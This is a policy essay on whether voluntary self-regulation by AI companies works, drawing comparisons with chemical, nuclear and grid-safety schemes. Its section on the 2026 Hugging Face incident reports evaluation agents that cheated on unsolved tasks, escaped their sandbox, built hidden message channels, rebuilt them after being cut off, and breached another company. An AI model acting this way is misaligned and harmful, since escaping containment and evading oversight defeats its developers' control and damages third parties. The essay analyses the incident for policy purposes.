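On the little evidence so far, BSA's request for prompt removal from scope fits the security explanation, since a group seeking a lasting advantage for its members would have no reason to ask for it. Anthropic's willingness to accept other proof from small firms also fits. The automatic move of Glasswing members into the top tier looks more like protecting established firms, though Anthropic may simply have wanted to avoid interrupting their work.

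Anthropic and OpenAI could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing how many applicants of each size they accepted and refused, and how long each group waited. BSA could address the last row now by adding a rule that no company may judge a competitor's application. This would not disadvantage its members if security is their only concern.

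## Do voluntary schemes deliver once they exist?

Fair rules for choosing applicants would achieve little if companies joined BSA's partnership and then ignored it. The partnership does not exist yet, so the best guide is how similar schemes have turned out. The NIST framework offers little evidence because the government never found out whether it made companies safer. Researchers know more about the chemical and nuclear industries, which both began to regulate themselves after disasters. The promises AI companies have made to governments since 2023 offer another comparison.

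### The chemical industry's experiment

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole American chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that associations have imposed such codes only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

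In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 practices but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could technically comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently broke the codes but had never done so.

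*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the EPA, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, counting a pound of the most dangerous substances as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

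Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was statistically significant in the simpler models but not once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse. But none of the models showed members improving faster, which was what the programme had promised.

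The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Companies outside the programme cut emissions faster after 1990, while members kept to about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to companies that had not joined.

Membership has been described as a "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones. A polluter could join, point to the codes after an accident and do little else. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three problems with such schemes: bad performers have the most to gain from joining, members can slack off after joining, and companies that stay out still benefit from the industry's better reputation.

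In later work, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants emitted about 16% more than comparable plants, but in a separate study they found that the programme had cut accidents by more than half. Accidents make the news and embarrass the whole industry, but slow solvent leaks usually don't. Members may therefore have worked hardest to prevent the failures that outsiders could see.

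The association eventually toughened the programme, and by 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with checks by outsiders, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report partly credited his research with Lenox for improving the programme. He concludes that successful schemes usually have outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum where members can revise the rules.

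### The nuclear industry and its regulator

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and grades their plants, then shares the results privately among the operators' chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face the others.

King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He also identified advantages that INPO had over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and they competed less with each other because the government regulated electricity prices. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

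Rees studied one industry in depth and had no comparison group, so he offers weaker evidence of cause than King and Lenox. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and may deserve much of the credit. Still, INPO's inspectors could find out what was happening inside a plant, and operators knew that somebody could close it. In its first decade, Responsible Care had neither inspectors like these nor a threat of closure.

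AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete far harder. A utility lost almost nothing by sharing a safety lesson with another utility, but an AI company that explains how it contained a dangerous model may help a rival release one.

### Why companies regulate themselves at all

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued in 2000 that companies often regulate themselves to head off a law. Suppose a pollution law would be worth $50 million to the public, and campaigning for it would cost $20 million. If companies do nothing, the campaign is worthwhile. If they make voluntary cuts worth slightly more than $30 million, the law would add less than the campaign costs, so the public has no reason to campaign. The companies save the cost of the remaining cuts, and the public is slightly better off than if it had paid to get the law.

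But if the campaign would cost $60 million, nobody would run it, and the companies could safely do nothing. The model therefore predicts more voluntary effort where the threat of law is greater. Maxwell and his colleagues found that companies did cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups.

This is good news for a voluntary AI scheme while Congress is seriously considering a law. But the theory assumes that companies can't easily undo their cuts once the campaign ends. A factory that has installed expensive filters will probably keep them, while an AI company can abandon a waiting period overnight. If companies agreed to a phased rollout and Congress then lost interest, the main reason to keep the agreement might disappear.

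### A pledge by software makers

The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched a voluntary pledge for software makers, Secure by Design, in May 2024. It began with 68 companies, including BSA members such as Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and more than 200 others joined later. Signatories promised to try to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication, shipping fewer products with default passwords and publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy.

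The goals in CISA's pledge were more specific than Responsible Care's codes, but each company chose its own measures and wrote its own progress report. CISA did not grade the companies or check their figures, and the pledge had no penalties. Some companies reported real improvements, but large software makers were already under pressure from customers and attackers to make these changes. Nobody has compared signatories with similar companies that did not sign, so it is hard to say what the pledge added.

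### What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The first big promises by AI companies are old enough to judge. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered testing models for dangers such as hacking, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights from theft. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

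*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored companies on 30 yes-or-no tests of the commitments, such as whether a company offered rewards for finding flaws, using evidence from what each had published by the end of 2024. The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

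Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. That may partly reflect sensible secrecy, since describing defences in detail could help thieves. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a zero means only that outsiders found no proof. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were also not mainly developers of frontier models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each type of company and let the public check the results. Their study has no baseline, so it cannot show whether signing changed what companies did.

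In May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more signed later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that defined intolerable levels of risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

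METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies of this kind in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If all twelve are signatories, 60% of the 20 companies that signed have published a policy, which is the easiest part of the promise. It is harder to follow the policy when it is inconvenient. Companies also set their own risk levels and judge for themselves whether a model has reached them.

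A dispute in February 2026 showed how difficult it is to check whether a company has kept a voluntary commitment. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written itself, and it had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

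### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more direct test of voluntary promises. OpenAI had signed both sets of commitments and had the best score in the 2025 study.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found routes to the internet and to each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the following dates.

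| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left the first message for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation and began to close the routes it had found |
| 8 July | Agents rebuilt their message board in the repaired system and got back online |
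| 10–12 July | Agents found Hugging Face passwords online and broke into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it linked them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a full technical report |

The White House commitments encouraged companies to test models for hacking ability, and OpenAI was running such a test when it lost control of its models. To measure their full abilities, it had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. Neither set of commitments, as publicly described, specified how securely a company should run such a test.

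The commitments also called for sharing information about dangerous capabilities with other companies and governments. It is unclear whether OpenAI told anyone outside the company about the activity its staff had seen in May. Its leaders may not have understood that activity, since OpenAI says the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

The Seoul promise not to develop models with intolerable risks had little effect before the attack. OpenAI restarted the tests after repairing its systems, and in late July it said it would review the incident under its own safety framework once its investigation was complete. The framework seems to have worked better afterwards. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability, and that the company had paused some internal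 work until it had stronger security. No law required this sacrifice, although OpenAI made it when the whole industry was watching.

OpenAI went public within two days of the alert, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Silence would have been very risky because the police already had a report, so this quick disclosure is weak evidence of how OpenAI would have handled an attack that no victim had noticed.

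OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate on terms it set, and they published 91 pages. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mission Local reports that they could study the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) reports only 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May.

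California's investigators had fewer limits. The state subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and its complaint alleges dozens of loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had not made public by November, four months after the attack. Some incidents may have been minor, but if the state is right, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures left out most of what it told investigators.

### California's law did not apply either

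Binding law did no better in July. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack arguably met some of these conditions, but probably not all.

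The conditions are also backwards, because a state often needs a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or how dangerous it was. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report surprising behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, and would give them more time for less urgent cases. They would also let an agency update the list as people learn more.

SB 53 is narrow partly because of a compromise. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The July attack is therefore much stronger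 evidence against a weak law than against a strong one.

### The case for binding rules

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to the leaders of the Senate on 16 September. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that AI companies have made progress with voluntary agreements, but argue that these agreements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That is a fair description of the terms OpenAI set for its outside investigators.

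The signatories want the government to set enforceable safety standards and require independent audits. They also want models evaluated both before internal use and before sale. That would address the July attack, which was caused mainly by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The letter does not specify what the standards should contain or which agency should write them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in a letter to President Trump on 11 May covering companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argues that limits based on a model's technical features go out of date. A spending test would avoid the problem with the FRONTIER Act, whose computing threshold many recent models fall below.

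The group wanted CAISI to develop the tests and the government to buy only from developers that had passed them. This would put immediate pressure on companies without a new law, though it would have little effect on a developer that didn't need federal contracts. The group also recommended that officials not review a company with which their agency had a legal or contract dispute, which could matter in cases like Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

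The letter also asked for incident reports whether or not a model was on sale, because outsiders had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview during its restricted release. This is a problem for any phased rollout, since limiting access to a short list of trusted users did not keep others out.

### The worries about binding rules

The main objections to binding rules are that they arrive late, that agencies lack the skill to write them, and that companies will complete the paperwork instead of reducing the danger. All three have some support. The federal rule on reporting cyber incidents is still unfinished more than four years after Congress ordered it. SB 53 took effect with definitions that did not cover the first major incident.

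The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that people with the expertise to test frontier models properly increasingly work for private companies. The science of testing is also unsettled. Tests become outdated as models improve, and a certificate issued in March may mean little by June if the developer has changed the system. A law that locked in today's tests could give false assurance.

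But voluntary schemes have the same problem with measurement, and Responsible Care is a clear case of box-ticking. Its members could complete over 100 practices on paper without polluting less. Box-ticking is a risk under both voluntary and binding rules whenever somebody checks the paperwork and not the result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* gives the better argument for starting with voluntary rules. They are quick to write, and companies that help write them have less reason to fight them. But the article treats them as a first stage and warns that leaving them in place indefinitely could mean a decade of promises with nobody to enforce them.

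### Self-regulation with a supervisor

Some proposals try to keep the industry's speed and knowledge while adding enforcement. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices stockbrokers. AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous skills, including hacking. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. The White House was considering a similar plan that month, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

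The obvious worry is that the industry would pay for its own supervisor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. FINRA tries to address this with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, although critics say that public members can have conflicts of interest too. The council's experts suggest that companies could pay for shared testing tools, but that only neutral funders would pay for deciding what counts as safe.

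Unlike FINRA, an AI body would also be a major target for foreign spies, because its staff would have early access to every leading model and know the weaknesses of each. BSA's partnership would have some of the same problem, since its records would show which organisations held a restricted model.

Reliability standards for the North American power grid began as voluntary and later became compulsory. Utilities set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a major blackout in the north-east, and for decades nobody could force them to follow its standards. In 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules and recommended making the rules compulsory. Congress did so in 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in 2007.

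NERC still drafts the standards, and the industry votes on them. The federal regulator can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject. This process keeps engineers involved, but it is slow. Utilities did not have to comply with one major update to the cybersecurity standards until July 2016, more than two and a half years after the regulator approved it. Rivals could catch up with a frontier AI model several times over in that period. A body like NERC could reasonably set rules for running dangerous tests, which change slowly, but it would be a poor choice for deciding who should get next month's model.

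A lighter method is to make companies keep promises they wrote themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (O'Melveny). This makes much of the Seoul commitment binding on companies subject to California law. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on this requirement. The weakness is that each company still decides what its framework says. In August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anybody was complying.

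### What the successful schemes had in common

INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked. The table compares both with the 2023 White House commitments and with what BSA proposes.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House commitments | BSA's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No, 130 to 160 companies | Yes | Yes, 16 companies | Few developers, perhaps hundreds of users |
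| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Outside inspection | No | Yes, by INPO's own staff | No | Not proposed |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, with the regulator behind it | None | None proposed |
| Threat of law | Moderate | Constant | Weak after the 2024 election | Growing |

Two industries are too few to show which of these matters most. Responsible Care suggests that a shared reputation is not enough, since chemical companies badly needed to win back public trust, yet members did not cut emissions faster than non-members. King and Lenox conclude that penalties probably have to come from "informed outsiders". An association has trouble punishing the members that pay for it, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. Outsiders can't do much unless they know what members are doing. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only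 because the law already required factories to report their emissions.

AI has no equivalent of those reports. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to systematically log cases of misbehaving agents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. A voluntary partnership could require this of its members.

Penalties would be easier to arrange for defenders than for developers. A security company that mishandled a model or hid its results could lose valuable early access in the next rollout. BSA has not proposed this penalty, but it would not require a law. A developer that broke the rules would lose only its membership and could sell its model to everyone the same day. Pressure on developers has to come from elsewhere, such as federal purchasing, a supervisor like the one FINRA has, or the prospect of a law.
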